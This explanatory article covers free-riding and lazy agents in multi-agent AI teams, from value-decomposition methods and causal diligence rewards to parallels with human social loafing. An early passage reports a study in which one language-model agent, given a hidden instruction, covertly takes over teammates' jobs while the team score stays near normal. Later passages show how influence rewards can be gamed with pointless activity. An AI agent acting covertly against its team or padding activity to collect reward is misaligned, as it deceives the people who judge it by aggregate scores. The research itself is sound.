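# Free-riding and lazy agents hidden inside high-scoring multi-agent teams

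## What free-riding means in a team of AI agents

A multi-agent team is a group of AI agents that work on one task and succeed or fail together. An agent here is a program that repeatedly takes in information about its situation and chooses an action. Some agents are small neural networks that move a character around a game. Others run on large language models (LLMs), the text-writing systems behind chatbots, and act by sending messages, writing code or issuing commands. An agent is free-riding when it shares in the team's result while contributing little or nothing to it, whatever the cause.

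Heo, Kim and Suh (2026), in *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, put four copies of the same language model into a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Two players carry ingredients to the cutting boards, one moves the slices into pots, and one minds the pots and serves. They can chat as they work, and the team is scored on the number of soups it serves in 180 seconds. A team score is a single number like this that measures the whole team's result. Other examples are the number of matches won and the share of test questions the team got right.

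In some runs, the researchers gave one carrier a hidden instruction to take over its teammates' jobs, tuned so that the carrier strayed about 30% of the time. The soup count stayed fairly close to that of a normal team, so someone who read only the count would have had little reason to look at that player.

### Two teams with the same score

Suppose that agent A can solve 90 of 100 tasks alone, and agent B reads A's answer to each task and repeats it. The team scores 90, and B's own record also shows 90 correct answers. If B is replaced by an agent that solves the same 90 tasks without seeing A's work, the team still scores 90. The score doesn't show that if A crashed halfway through, B would have nobody left to copy from, while its replacement would carry on as before.

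That example depends on A and B solving the same 90 tasks. Two agents can work separately and still fail on the same tasks. But if each solved 90% of the tasks and their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail on only about one task in a hundred, so a team that gets credit whenever either member is right would score about 99. Also assuming unrelated mistakes, two members who each solve only 68 of 100 tasks would score about 90 together, because both would fail on about a tenth of the tasks (0.32 × 0.32). That team needs both members to reach 90, the same score as the team with the copier.

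Shared mistakes are the more realistic assumption for language models. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes estimates of how strongly group members' right and wrong answers are correlated, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). The estimates are 0.56 to 0.85 for language models that debate a question and 0.02 to 0.35 for human groups. Debating models read each other's answers, so some of that agreement may come from copying.

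The credit assignment problem is working out how much each part of a system contributed to the success of the whole. Kapoor (2018), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and thinks it "extremely doubtful" that an outcome such as a win or a loss carries enough information to solve it. The example supports this. Equal shares would give A and B 45 points each, which is plainly wrong for the copier. In the second team, the right split is unclear because either member alone is worth the full 90.

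The problem matters most when the agents also learn from the score. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The policy is the rule that sets how likely the agent is to take each action in each situation. Even a lone agent has trouble telling which of its past actions earned a reward, and an agent in a team must also work out whether a teammate's actions earned it. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that an agent with a limited view can receive reward for something a teammate did out of sight, and then learn as if its own action had caused the reward.

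Language models that work as a team are often not trained together, but measuring each agent's contribution is no easier than in jointly trained teams. A reviewer's comment on a piece of code helps only if the programmer reads it and acts on it. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a central difficulty, because the same message can matter a great deal or not at all, depending on where it appears and what the other agents do with it. *Agents that Matter* (2026) adds that an agent's contribution depends on its assigned role as well as the ability of the underlying model, so an agent may contribute little because of the role it was given.

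### Idle, copying, redundant or in reserve

Four quite different agents can look alike to somebody who has the team score and only a rough idea of who did what.

An idle agent does nothing, or does something trivial such as pacing back and forth. If it learned in training to do this while a teammate does the work, it is a lazy agent. "Lazy" describes the behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent wants to avoid effort, which many training set-ups don't penalise anyway. The agent idles because, during training, idling came to look like the best available action.

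A copying agent is harder to spot because its log is full of answers, which are often right and sometimes come with paragraphs of reasoning. It is still detectable because its answer comes after a teammate's and changes when that teammate's answer changes.

Redundant agents do real work. It just happens to be work that a teammate would have done anyway, so taking one of them away changes nothing. In the second team above, B is redundant, and so is A. It would be odd to call either of them a free-rider, even though each adds nothing as long as the other is there, because the team has earned its result twice over. (Whoever pays for the computing may care less about the distinction.)

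An agent held in reserve can also look like a free-rider, like a goalkeeper whose team rarely allows a shot or a checker that matters only when the main agent makes an uncommon error. Suppose it rescues the team on 2% of tasks. In a trial of 20 tasks, the chance that none of them needs it is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about two in three, so most trials of that length would wrongly make it appear to contribute nothing. A longer trial with the agent removed would reveal its value. However, removing an idle partner, a copier or a redundant worker still leaves the team's score unchanged, so telling those three apart requires looking at what each of them did.

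### Loafing in human groups

The terms "loafing" and "free-riding" come from research on people. That research is usually traced to Max Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who measured in the 1880s how well men could push or pull a load, and published the results in 1913. For decades psychologists knew the work only through a 1927 German summary, which reported that pairs pulled at 93% of the sum of their individual efforts, groups of three at 85% and groups of eight at 49%. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, went back to the original article and found that comparing groups with individuals had been a side interest for Ringelmann. He attributed the groups' shortfall to lost coordination, though he knew that motivation could play a part.

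Lost coordination means that people try as hard as ever but their efforts don't combine well, for instance because they pull at slightly different moments. Lost effort means that they try less. Both lower the group's total force, so the total alone can't distinguish them. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) separated the two in *The Ringelmann Effect*. They blindfolded 36 students and stationed confederates behind them, who swayed the rope and made sounds of exertion without pulling. Each student believed that others were helping but actually pulled alone, so any drop in force came from lost effort. Students pulled at 85% of their solo force with two imaginary helpers and at 86% with five. In a companion experiment, real groups of six pulled at 78%. On these figures, lost effort explains nearly all of the shortfall in groups of two or three, and about two thirds of it (14 points out of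 22) in groups of six.

In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latane, Williams and Harkins (1979) named the loss of effort social loafing and studied it using clapping and shouting instead of rope-pulling. In their first experiment, groups of six produced 40% of the sum of their members' solo sound pressures. We can infer almost nothing about effort from this figure, because unsynchronised voices partly cancel out. Six people shouting at full effort should produce about 2.4 times the pressure of one (the square root of six), which is 41% of the sum.

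In the second experiment, which provides the main evidence, the students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a shouting crowd. On some trials, a student believed that five others were shouting too, when nobody else was. On those trials, the students shouted at 74% of their solo intensity.

One explanation that Latane and colleagues offer is that when nobody can tell who contributed what, and a group of *n* people shares the credit equally, each member gets back only 1/*n* of whatever their own effort adds. They also get 1/*n* of what everybody else adds, even if they do nothing. The harder the work, the more tempting it is to become a "free rider", a term that Latane and colleagues take from the economist Mancur Olson. If this explanation is right, the solution is to make each person's output visible and reward it.

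In *Dispensability of member effort and group motivation losses*, Kerr and Bruun (1983) used some tasks on which a group does as well as its best member, and others on which it does only as well as its worst. Motivation fell as these groups grew, even though each member's performance was identifiable at every group size. Kerr and Bruun attribute this to people trying less hard when they feel dispensable. If only the best result counts, a weak member has little reason to try hard. A pair of agents that gets credit whenever either one is right has the same structure. A 1993 meta-analysis of 78 studies by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams found social loafing across many kinds of task and population. It was strongly influenced by whether anyone could evaluate the individual's work and how meaningful the task was.

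Researchers disagree about how much of this applies to machines. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* finds a much steeper shortfall in groups of language models than in groups of people, but presents the parallel as a structural analogy, not as evidence of social loafing. Heo and colleagues are similarly wary of the human categories, which they write "rest on social-cognitive mechanisms our agents do not share". *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) applies the psychology more directly. It models how language models behave among peers on social loafing and on diffusion of responsibility, in which each person in a crowd feels less responsible. The cautious position looks better supported, because falling output alone doesn't reveal its cause even in people, which is why Ingham and colleagues needed the blindfolds.

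### Training, agreement and incentives

Three causes of passivity recur in AI teams. The first is training, which can make an agent passive even when it has no incentive to slack. Sunehag and colleagues, who coined the term "lazy agent", describe a pair in which one agent learns something useful and the other's clumsy experiments then lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to keep out of the way. The 1/*n* arithmetic doesn't apply here because each agent learns from the full team reward, and idling saves an agent nothing if its actions carry no individual penalty. The passivity is a failure of learning, and it can persist even when two active agents would earn a higher reward.

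Conformity can cause free-riding without any further training. A language model that reads its teammates' answers may replace its own answer with theirs simply because they differ, regardless of the reasons they give. It then becomes a copying agent, but the team score won't suffer if its peers are right. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* isolates the trigger by leaving out any live exchange of messages, so the model responds only to the prospect of a group.

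An agent can have an incentive to free-ride when it has a payoff of its own. Suppose each of four agents can spend 1 unit from its own budget to add 3 units to a pot that all four share equally. An agent that contributes gets 0.75 back, so it loses 0.25, while the team gains 2. An agent that pursues its own payoff will therefore leave the work to the others, much like Olson's free rider. Rewarding each agent for its visible contributions would change this incentive, but it would be a poor remedy where a teammate was going to finish the job anyway, because it would encourage redundant work.

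## Two agents in a grid world: the lazy-agent problem in value decomposition

The term "lazy agent" comes from experiments by Sunehag and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. They put two simulated players in small mazes, gave the pair a single shared reward, and compared several ways of training them. The most obvious way is to use one centralised learner, which receives what both players see and picks an action for each of them at once. Each player has eight actions (six ways to move or turn, a harmless beam of light, and standing still), so the learner has 64 combinations to try. In the mazes, it learned inefficient policies in which one player was active and the other did next to nothing.

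### How the second player learns to stand still

A reinforcement learner has to explore by trying actions it doesn't currently rate highest. Once player A has learned something useful, player B's exploration reduces the team's reward. Each attempt that does so lowers the learner's estimate for the action B tried, until standing still ranks highest. B then gets too little practice to improve, so the low estimates stay accurate.

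Sunehag and colleagues illustrate this with a two-player football team whose reward is the number of goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A scores from 40% of its shots and B from 10%. If A takes all 100 shots, the team scores 40 goals. If B takes 20 of them to explore, A scores 32 and B scores 2, for a total of 34. B's shots lower the team's reward, so B learns to leave the shooting to A.

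Leaving the shooting to A is sensible specialisation if B will always be a poor shot, and B can still pass or draw defenders away. It becomes a failure if B would have improved with practice. Suppose that a practised B would score as often as A, and that each would score from half their shots because defenders had to watch both. The team could then get 50 goals from 100 chances. Instead it stays at 40, which looks fine without the 50 for comparison.

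The illustration goes back to a doctoral thesis, *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, in which Hausknecht (2016) trained attackers in a simulated football game called Half Field Offense. Seven attackers that trained alone scored on 80% to 100% of their attempts at an empty goal, so a second attacker was unnecessary. When a single controller ran two attackers, it used only one of them. Hausknecht also tested two attackers against a goalkeeper, where a pass or a cross might have helped. Pairs with partly shared networks, or with a shared store of past experience, scored reasonably often, but they relied on individual attacks and never learned to pass or cross. The goal percentage did not show this lack of cooperation.

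### Costly exploration or a narrow view?

Sunehag and colleagues give the exploration account in their introduction, but their abstract says that the lazy-agent problem "arises due to partial observability", meaning that the players see only part of the maze. The two explanations suggest different remedies. Giving the players a wider view might fix partial observability, but it wouldn't reduce the reward the team loses through B's early mistakes.

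In these mazes, a player sees only two squares to either side and four squares ahead, so much of what its teammate does is out of sight. This narrow view explains much about independent learners, which train separately on the team reward and can mistake a teammate's unseen success for their own.

That explanation fits the centralised learner poorly. That learner receives both players' views and chooses both players' actions, so it has what it needs to connect a reward with the player that earned it. The two views together still leave much of the maze uncovered, but they include the event that earned the reward. Yet the centralised learner is the case in which Sunehag and colleagues describe one active player and one lazy one. The reward the team loses when B explores looks like the better explanation there. Their experiments can't settle it, because every player had the same narrow window.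 A run with the whole maze in view would have tested this directly. If B still stood idle, the narrow view could hardly be to blame.

### Splitting the team's value into a sum

The remedy that Sunehag and colleagues proposed is the value-decomposition network, or VDN. It builds on Q-learning, in which an agent estimates a Q-value for each action, the total future reward it can expect after taking that action. A VDN estimates the Q-value of the whole team as a sum with one term for each agent. For two agents,

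Q(team) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂)

where h₁ is everything that agent 1 has seen and done so far, and a₁ is the action it is considering. Each term depends only on that agent's own history and action.

Training compares the sum of Q₁ and Q₂ with a target made up of the latest reward and the estimated value of what comes next, then adjusts both agents' networks to shrink the difference. Neither Q₁ nor Q₂ has a target of its own. The derivative of the sum with respect to each term is 1, so both networks receive the same error signal. If the sum is too low, training pushes both terms up equally.

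The same push can produce different credit for the two agents because they see different things. Suppose that B is about to deliver an item while A walks down an empty corridor. When the reward arrives, training raises B's value for carrying an item next to the drop point and A's value for walking down an empty corridor. But A often walks down empty corridors when nobody delivers anything. The sum is then too high, and training lowers A's value again. B's value stays up because a delivery nearly always follows. Sunehag and colleagues plotted the two terms during a game and found roughly this separation. One agent's value spiked just before its own delivery, although the game never identified which agent had made the delivery.

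After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. This also maximises the sum, so the agents no longer need central coordination.

Summing the agents' values makes it much clearer who earned what, but it doesn't make exploration less disruptive. If B blunders into A's path and delays a delivery, a VDN correctly lowers B's value for moving. Even correct credit assignment can therefore teach B to stay still.

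### Seven tasks, and a lazy agent that summaries leave out

Sunehag and colleagues tested the method on three games. In Fetch, the players collect an item on the far side of the map, which earns the team 3 points, and carry it back to a drop point for another 5. In Switch, they start at opposite ends of the map and each has to reach the other end, so in a narrow corridor one may have to back out to let the other past. In Checkers, apples and lemons are worth different amounts depending on who eats them. Fetch and Switch each had three maps (open, one corridor and two corridors), so with Checkers there were seven tasks.

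The researchers trained nine designs on every task (the text says eight, but the table lists nine). Each design had ten runs of 50,000 episodes per task, from different random starting points. Separate agents trained with value decomposition did much better than either independent learners or the centralised learner with its 64 joint actions. A hybrid with centralised inputs that still learned its value as a sum scored in between.

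In Fetch with one corridor, the plain VDN, in which each agent had its own network weights, produced a lazy agent even though VDN was designed to prevent this. Sunehag and colleagues report the result in one sentence, but conclude that their networks "do not suffer from the same problems" as the older approaches. Later summaries tend to repeat the conclusion. For instance, *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes lazy agents as a common problem when a learner estimates one overall value for the team, and presents VDN among the methods proposed to solve it.

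The paper doesn't explain why it was this task, but the map may be the reason. An untrained player that wanders into a single corridor blocks the carrier in both directions, so exploration is probably most harmful there.

An idle partner would also be easy to overlook on this map. One active player still earns 8 points per round trip. On the open map, two players who time their trips well can deliver about twice as often as one. In a single corridor they have to get past each other, so the gain from a second player is presumably smaller, and a lone worker's score falls less far short of the best possible. The researchers could compare the score with that of a design that had solved the task. They give no separate measure of how much each player did, only the team's rewards and their own diagnosis. (Later work on StarCraft and football teams defines laziness by an agent's causal effect on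 what happens next.)

### Why sharing weights helped in Fetch and hurt in Checkers

The fix for one-corridor Fetch was weight sharing, which means that both players run on the same network weights. Whatever training changes for one player, it changes for the other. Sunehag and colleagues connect this with a property they call agent invariance. Write h for the list of all the agents' histories, π for the policy that turns those histories into behaviour, and p for any reordering of the agents. The policy is agent invariant if

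π(p(h)) = p(π(h))

A player's behaviour depends on its history and not on which player it is, so two players that swapped histories would also swap behaviour.

This breaks the vicious circle that kept B from practising. When A learns to fetch, B can fetch too, so B's attempts are no longer much worse than A's and exploring with B no longer lowers the team's score as much. An invariant policy can't make a player permanently idle just because it is player 2, but it can still make any player stand still in some situations, such as when waiting at the mouth of the corridor. Fetch suits this arrangement because both players do the same job at different moments. Hausknecht had seen a similar effect in football, where sharing network parameters encouraged both attackers to take part even though one could have done the job alone.

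In Checkers, the two players should behave differently. The "sensitive" player earns the team 10 points for an apple and −10 for a lemon, while the other earns 1 and −1. A wall of lemons stands between the players and the apples, so the less sensitive player should eat lemons to clear a path and leave the apples to its teammate. If a single network controls both players without information about which is which, it has to give an apple the same value for both. Sunehag and colleagues attribute the trouble that shared weights caused to the tenfold difference in rewards.

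Checkers also shows that the points a player brings in can be a poor measure of its contribution. When the less sensitive player does its job well, it earns a string of −1s. A tally of points by player would therefore rank it below a teammate that stood still throughout.

One compromise is to share the weights but give the network a label for each player, called role information. The policy is then conditionally invariant, meaning that two players behave identically if they have the same history and the same label. Players trained this way learned one-corridor Fetch perfectly. They also did better than players with unlabelled sharing on Switch, where it helps if two players who meet in a corridor act differently. The network could in principle use the label to make player 2 lazy again, but this didn't happen in Fetch, which suggests that the shared practice mattered more than strict invariance.

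### When acting pays only if a teammate joins in

A team can also become idle before either agent has learned anything useful. *Adaptive Value Decomposition with Greedy Marginal Contribution Computation* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot whose two arms have to lift a heavy object together. Lifting together earns a reward, lifting alone wastes energy and is penalized, and staying still earns nothing.

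Suppose the reward is +10, the penalty is −12, and each arm is still acting at random, lifting half the time. Lifting then earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−12) = −1 on average. If the penalty falls only on the arm that lifted, staying still earns 0. Both arms therefore learn to stay still, and the pair gets 0 when it could have had 10.

The result changes if the whole team shares the penalty, as it does under a single team reward. An idle arm then also loses 12 whenever its partner lifts alone. If the partner lifts half the time, idling is worth −6 and lifting is worth −1, so lifting is better. In general, if the partner lifts with probability *p*, lifting is worth 22*p* − 12 and idling is worth −12*p*, so idling is better only when *p* is below about 35%.

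That condition is easy to meet in practice. If each arm has one lifting action and two useless ones, a partner that acts at random lifts a third of the time. Lifting is then worth about −4.67 and idling −4. Liu and colleagues point out that real tasks of this sort usually have a few cooperative actions among many useless ones. The problem also reinforces itself, because the less often one arm lifts, the less worthwhile lifting becomes for the other.

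Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. The learner judges an action by its average result over everything its teammates might do, including their mistakes, so it rates a safe action above one that needs a partner. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) gives the example of two hunters who have cornered a dangerous animal. Attacking together would work, but each hunter's partner initially behaves at random, so each learns that attacking gets it hurt.

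It can happen without any penalty. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) analyses two agents that can stay where they are for a safe reward of 1, or leave and receive 0 while waiting for the other. They can reach a state with a much higher reward only if both leave. If each leaves 1% of the time, then in 10,000 tries exactly one of them leaves about 200 times, and both leave about once. The losses are so much more frequent than the gains that learning pushes both agents to stay. The paper proves that agents that rarely leave at first will end up never leaving.

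This kind of idleness is usually easier to detect from the team score than the kind in Fetch. Two robot arms that never lift anything score 0, but when one player works and the other idles, the job still gets done. The safe reward of 1 is a less clear case, because a steady reward may look respectable to someone who doesn't know that the better state exists.

### What QMIX and later methods changed

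A plain sum can't express every way agents' actions combine. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) replaced it with a small network that mixes the agents' terms. Raising an agent's term must never lower the team's value (∂Q(team)/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*), and the network enforces this by using no negative weights. This rule is looser than a sum but still lets each agent choose its action from its own term alone. During training, QMIX also uses information about the full state of the game, which VDN ignores.

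Rashid and colleagues show the difference with a two-step game. In the first step, one agent chooses between a safe game, where the reward is always 7, and a risky game, where the reward is 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When the agents explore at random, the average reward in the risky game is 4.5 for an agent that chooses B and 2.5 overall. The best-fitting sum for the best outcome is therefore 4.5 + 4.5 − 2.5 = 6.5, which is less than 7, so VDN should prefer the safe game. In the experiment, VDN learned a value of 6.51 for that outcome, chose the safe game and received 7, while QMIX learned 8.00 and received 8. *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rewards to make the same point about VDN.

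Rashid and colleagues also tested both methods on battles in the video game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. QMIX did at least as well as VDN on all six maps and had its largest lead on maps that mixed different types of unit. The researchers measured the share of battles won, which doesn't show whether every unit joined the fight.

QMIX doesn't solve the lifting problem because it can't fully represent cases in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same moment, a limit Rashid and colleagues acknowledge. Lifting is good if the partner lifts and bad if it doesn't, so no single ranking of an arm's actions is right in both cases. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) tests a similar game with three actions per agent, where the best joint action gives a reward of 8 and attempting it alone gives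 −12. VDN valued the best joint action at −6.23 and QMIX valued it at −7.98. QTRAN and QPLEX, which don't have QMIX's restriction, valued it at 8.00 and 7.98.

But being able to represent the right values isn't enough. In *Weighted QMIX* (2020), eight agents play a hunting game with a penalty of 2 for trying to capture prey alone. QMIX never reached a positive score, and neither did QPLEX, even though it doesn't have QMIX's restriction on the values it can represent. Two weighted versions of QMIX, which give better joint actions more weight in training, solved the game. Having many joint actions adds another difficulty. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) describes a learner that keeps a separate value for every joint action. On the larger of two grids, it had almost never tried the joint action it ranked highest, so following its ranking amounted to trying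 new moves.

Tasks that any one agent could handle also cause problems. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) studied systems with four deteriorating components, each maintained by its own agent. When the system needed all four components, the learned policies were on average only 0.3% worse than a near-optimal central plan. When any one component was enough, they were on average 10.3% worse. A likely reason is that in the first case each agent should simply keep its own component working, whereas in the second a repair may be pointless if a teammate is already making one. The loss doesn't measure laziness, since agents can waste money on duplicate repairs as well as leave repairs undone. It would also have been easy to miss, because the learned policies beat the usual rules of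 thumb for maintenance. Bhustali and colleagues could measure it only because their systems were small enough to compute a near-optimal plan.

By late 2026, the 2017 comparison is mostly of historical interest, and it looks too harsh on learning directly from the team reward. *Avalon-M1* (2026) cites StarCraft results from 2020 and 2022 in which agents that learned from the team reward alone matched methods that divide the credit among agents. Those agents used a newer learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, and shared their weights. This is consistent with the Fetch results, where sharing weights achieved what summing the agents' values alone could not.

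*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes lazy agents as a persistent challenge for older learning agents and language models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists them among five recurring failures in teams of language models.

A newer approach, *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), gives each agent its own reward. A language model ranks situations by how well an agent is contributing, and training turns these rankings into the rewards. In one plotted episode of a rescue game, an agent lost reward at two moments when its teammate made significant progress while the agent itself did nothing special. Losing reward this way discourages idling, but the method could also penalize a Fetch player that stops at the mouth of the corridor to let its loaded teammate through.

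## StarCraft and football teams with rare rewards: laziness as lack of effect on the world

In the grid-world mazes, the second player learned to stand still because its mistakes reduced the team's reward. An agent can also end up idle when hardly anything it does is rewarded or penalized. Researchers call this a sparse-reward task and often study it in StarCraft battles and Google Research Football, a simulated football game.

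### When waiting and fighting earn the same

StarCraft agents normally train on a dense reward, which they receive for damage and kills along the way. *Stop Wandering, Find the Keys* (2024) rewards them only when every enemy is dead. *Credit Assignment and Efficient Exploration based on Influence Scope* (2025) gives +1 for a win and −1 for a defeat or for running out of time. Some earlier work called a task sparse but still gave rewards for individual deaths. Two methods that had done well on such partly sparse rewards struggled when only the final result counted.

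Suppose a Q-learner starts with every action valued at 0 and receives nothing until the team wins. After a thousand lost battles, it still values both firing and standing in a corner at 0. A penalty for losing doesn't help, since both actions then lead to the same −1. When the team wins by luck, every unit receives the reward, including the one in the corner.

An idle unit also makes that first win less likely. Suppose three units have to attack together, and each attacks half the time. All three attack at once on one try in eight. If one unit attacks only 10% of the time, that falls to one try in 40, so the team gets the reward a fifth as often.

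*Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained StarCraft teams on the final result alone. After 10 million steps, a standard method based on proximal policy optimisation had a win rate of 0% in three scenarios with Protoss units and 32% in one Terran scenario. A method that learned a more detailed reward from the same final results won 44%, 34% and 23% of the Protoss battles, so they were winnable. The standard method therefore failed to train winning Protoss teams, but we can't tell from the win rate whether their units stood idle or fought badly.

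A team that finds the reward while exploring doesn't always learn to get it reliably. *TMAE* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on a task in which agents push a box. With one method, the team succeeded in 233 episodes during exploration but won only 3.2% of its tests after training.

### Laziness defined by cause and effect

Liu, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Lazy Agents*, attribute some of these failures to lazy agents, which they say harm both exploration and the use of what a team has already learned. Their method, LAIES ("Lazy Agents Avoidance through Influencing External States"), starts from a causal graph of the agents and their environment, which is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects.

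External states are the parts of the world outside the agents, such as the enemies' health or the position of the ball. An agent's own position doesn't count, so a unit can't look busy just by pacing back and forth.

Liu and colleagues define a fully lazy agent by the causal effect of its actions on external states. For an action to have no causal effect means that

P(e′ | s, a₋ᵢ, do(aᵢ = x)) = P(e′ | s, a₋ᵢ, do(aᵢ = y))

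for every pair of actions x and y open to agent *i*. Here s is the current situation, a₋ᵢ is what the teammates do, and e′ is the external state that follows. In words, whichever action we make the agent take, the enemies or the ball are equally likely to end up in any given state.

The "do" marks an intervention, meaning we set the agent's action ourselves instead of observing which one it picks. Observation alone would mislead us if, for example, a unit fired mostly at enemies that its teammates were about to kill, because its shots would coincide with deaths it didn't cause.

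A team is fully lazy if its joint action has no effect. Teams need a separate definition because testing each agent individually can miss shared work. If two units fire at an enemy that one shot would kill, cancelling either shot alone changes nothing, but cancelling both would leave the enemy alive.

Read strictly, the equation describes an agent's position as much as its effort. It counts a unit that is out of range as fully lazy, because nothing the unit could do at that moment would affect an enemy, while a unit that holds its fire beside an enemy doesn't count as fully lazy, because shooting would have had an effect. Detecting the second unit requires measuring how much effect its chosen action had.

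### Paying for diligence

LAIES adds two rewards to the one the game provides. Individual diligence rewards an agent's own effect on external states, and collaborative diligence rewards the effect of the team together. The learner can't replay a battle with different actions, so LAIES trains a model to predict external states and uses it to compare the effects of the agents' actions with the effects of actions they could have taken.

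*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison by predicting the outcomes of the real action and many replacements, then averaging the differences between the real outcome and the others. Suppose a unit has six actions and only firing has an effect, which is to take 10 health points from an enemy. If the unit fires, all five alternatives differ from the real outcome by 10, so firing scores 10. If it waits, only one of the five alternatives, firing, differs by 10, so waiting still scores 2.

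Unlike the reward for winning, a diligence reward is available from the first battle. The first unit to wander into range and damage an enemy receives it, even if the team then loses.

Liu and colleagues report state-of-the-art results for LAIES on several tasks, including sparse-reward StarCraft and Google Research Football. Cao, Yang and colleagues later tested LAIES on two football counterattack drills in *Causality-Aware Efficient Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On the harder drill, LAIES won 50.0% of games, against 47.2% for VDN and 41.5% for QMIX, neither of which rewards diligence. On the easier one, LAIES won 68.0% and VDN won 70.1%. Cao and colleagues were promoting their own method, which won 63.6% on the harder drill and 70.6% on the easier one, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Still, it is hard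 to see a large benefit over plain value decomposition in these figures, and win rates don't measure whether LAIES made the players more active.

The rewards also depend on how accurate the model behind them is. On a map where five marines face six, Yu and colleagues' team won 95.6% of its battles with a well-trained model, 86.8% when the model got a quarter of the training updates, and 82.4% when they added heavy noise to it. The same learning algorithm won 90.5% with no reward for influence, so rewards from a bad model were worse than no influence rewards, presumably because they rewarded agents for effects they didn't have. The experiment used Yu and colleagues' method, but LAIES depends on the same kind of prediction.

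### Withholding the reward from bystanders

Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023), in *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, approach the problem from the other side. They leave active agents' rewards alone and withhold the team reward from agents that didn't help to cause it. Each agent learns separately with the update

Qᵢ ← (1 − α)Qᵢ + α[cᵢ × r + γ max Qᵢ(next)]

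where r is the team reward, α sets how far each update moves the estimate and γ discounts future reward. The new part is cᵢ, which is 1 if the agent's observations helped to cause the reward and 0 if they didn't. An agent with a 0 learns as if the team had earned nothing.

Pina and colleagues use "cause" in a weaker sense than LAIES does. They use Granger causality, in which one series of events causes another if knowing the past of the first improves predictions of the second. In practice, they first wrote a rule by hand for each game. In a hunting game where two of four agents must catch a prey together, an agent gets the reward if it could see a prey just before the capture. In StarCraft, an agent gets the reward for a hit if it could see an enemy at the time. Both rules would reward an agent that stood nearby and watched.

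They then trained a neural network to detect these relationships from recordings of successful episodes. It agreed with the handwritten rules in 95% and 87% of cases on two StarCraft maps, and in 68% and 67% in the hunting game and a tree-cutting game. In most of its errors, the network credited an agent that the rule would have excluded. Pina and colleagues consider this the less harmful mistake, since the agent then receives the ordinary team reward. The percentages measure agreement with the rules, so if a rule credits a bystander, the network is marked correct for crediting it too.

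In one StarCraft map, five units face a single enemy. With independent learning, only two of the five learned to shoot, while the other three roamed around. When the network was used to assign the reward to individual agents, all five fired. Pina and colleagues conclude that a team can solve a task without every member having learned to cooperate. Independent learners could solve most of the games they tested, but agents on the same team differed widely in how many shots or captures they made.

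It is debatable whether those three units needed fixing. Two shooters may be enough against one enemy, so teaching the other three to shoot could just make them redundant instead of idle. Pina and colleagues reply that a unit that has learned to fight will be useful in a harder battle where everyone is needed, while a lazy one won't. That seems right, but they only propose this transfer and don't test it. A task that is easy for the team can also be hard to learn. QMIX, for example, performed erratically on the same map over three runs.

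The two approaches differ most when rewards are rare. Withholding a reward does nothing until the team has earned one, so it can't help a team that never wins. Diligence rewards can help such a team, but they encourage activity before anyone knows whether it is useful.

### Useless activity and useful stillness

Yu and colleagues write that "strong influence is not necessarily useful." In their example from a hunting game, one agent forces a teammate off its route, which leaves the team in a worse position to catch the prey. In a football example from Cao and colleagues, players pass and move far from the goal without getting closer to scoring. As a hypothetical illustration, if a goal is worth 1 and each touch that moves the ball earns a bonus of 0.01, then 200 pointless touches earn as much as two goals.

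The objection applies to a family of methods. *Social influence*, which Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced in 2019, rewards an agent for changing what other agents do. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that this reward does so whether or not anyone benefits. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise rewards an agent for the sum of its effects on each teammate, in addition to the team reward.

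LAIES has some protection because its designers choose which external states count. Rewarding agents for damaging enemies, for example, is a reasonable guess at what wins battles. However, Sun and colleagues object that choosing these states requires knowing in advance which parts of the world matter, which is often the hardest thing to discover when rewards are rare.

The measure also has the opposite problem, because it can count useful stillness as laziness. When the ball is at the far end of the pitch, nothing a goalkeeper does will affect it in the next moment, so the keeper is fully lazy by the equation above. It could earn more for diligence by leaving the goal to chase the ball, even though it should stay near the goal.

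The definition works better when standing still has an immediate effect. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) describes a grid game in which an agent can stand in a laser beam of its own colour so that teammates can pass. If the agent stepped aside, the beam would get through, so the motionless agent has a causal effect. VDN and QMIX both failed to complete this game. The game's designers suspected that the methods failed because crossing a beam earns no reward, but *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* notes that the designers gave no evidence for this.

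### Looking further ahead, and checking for benefit

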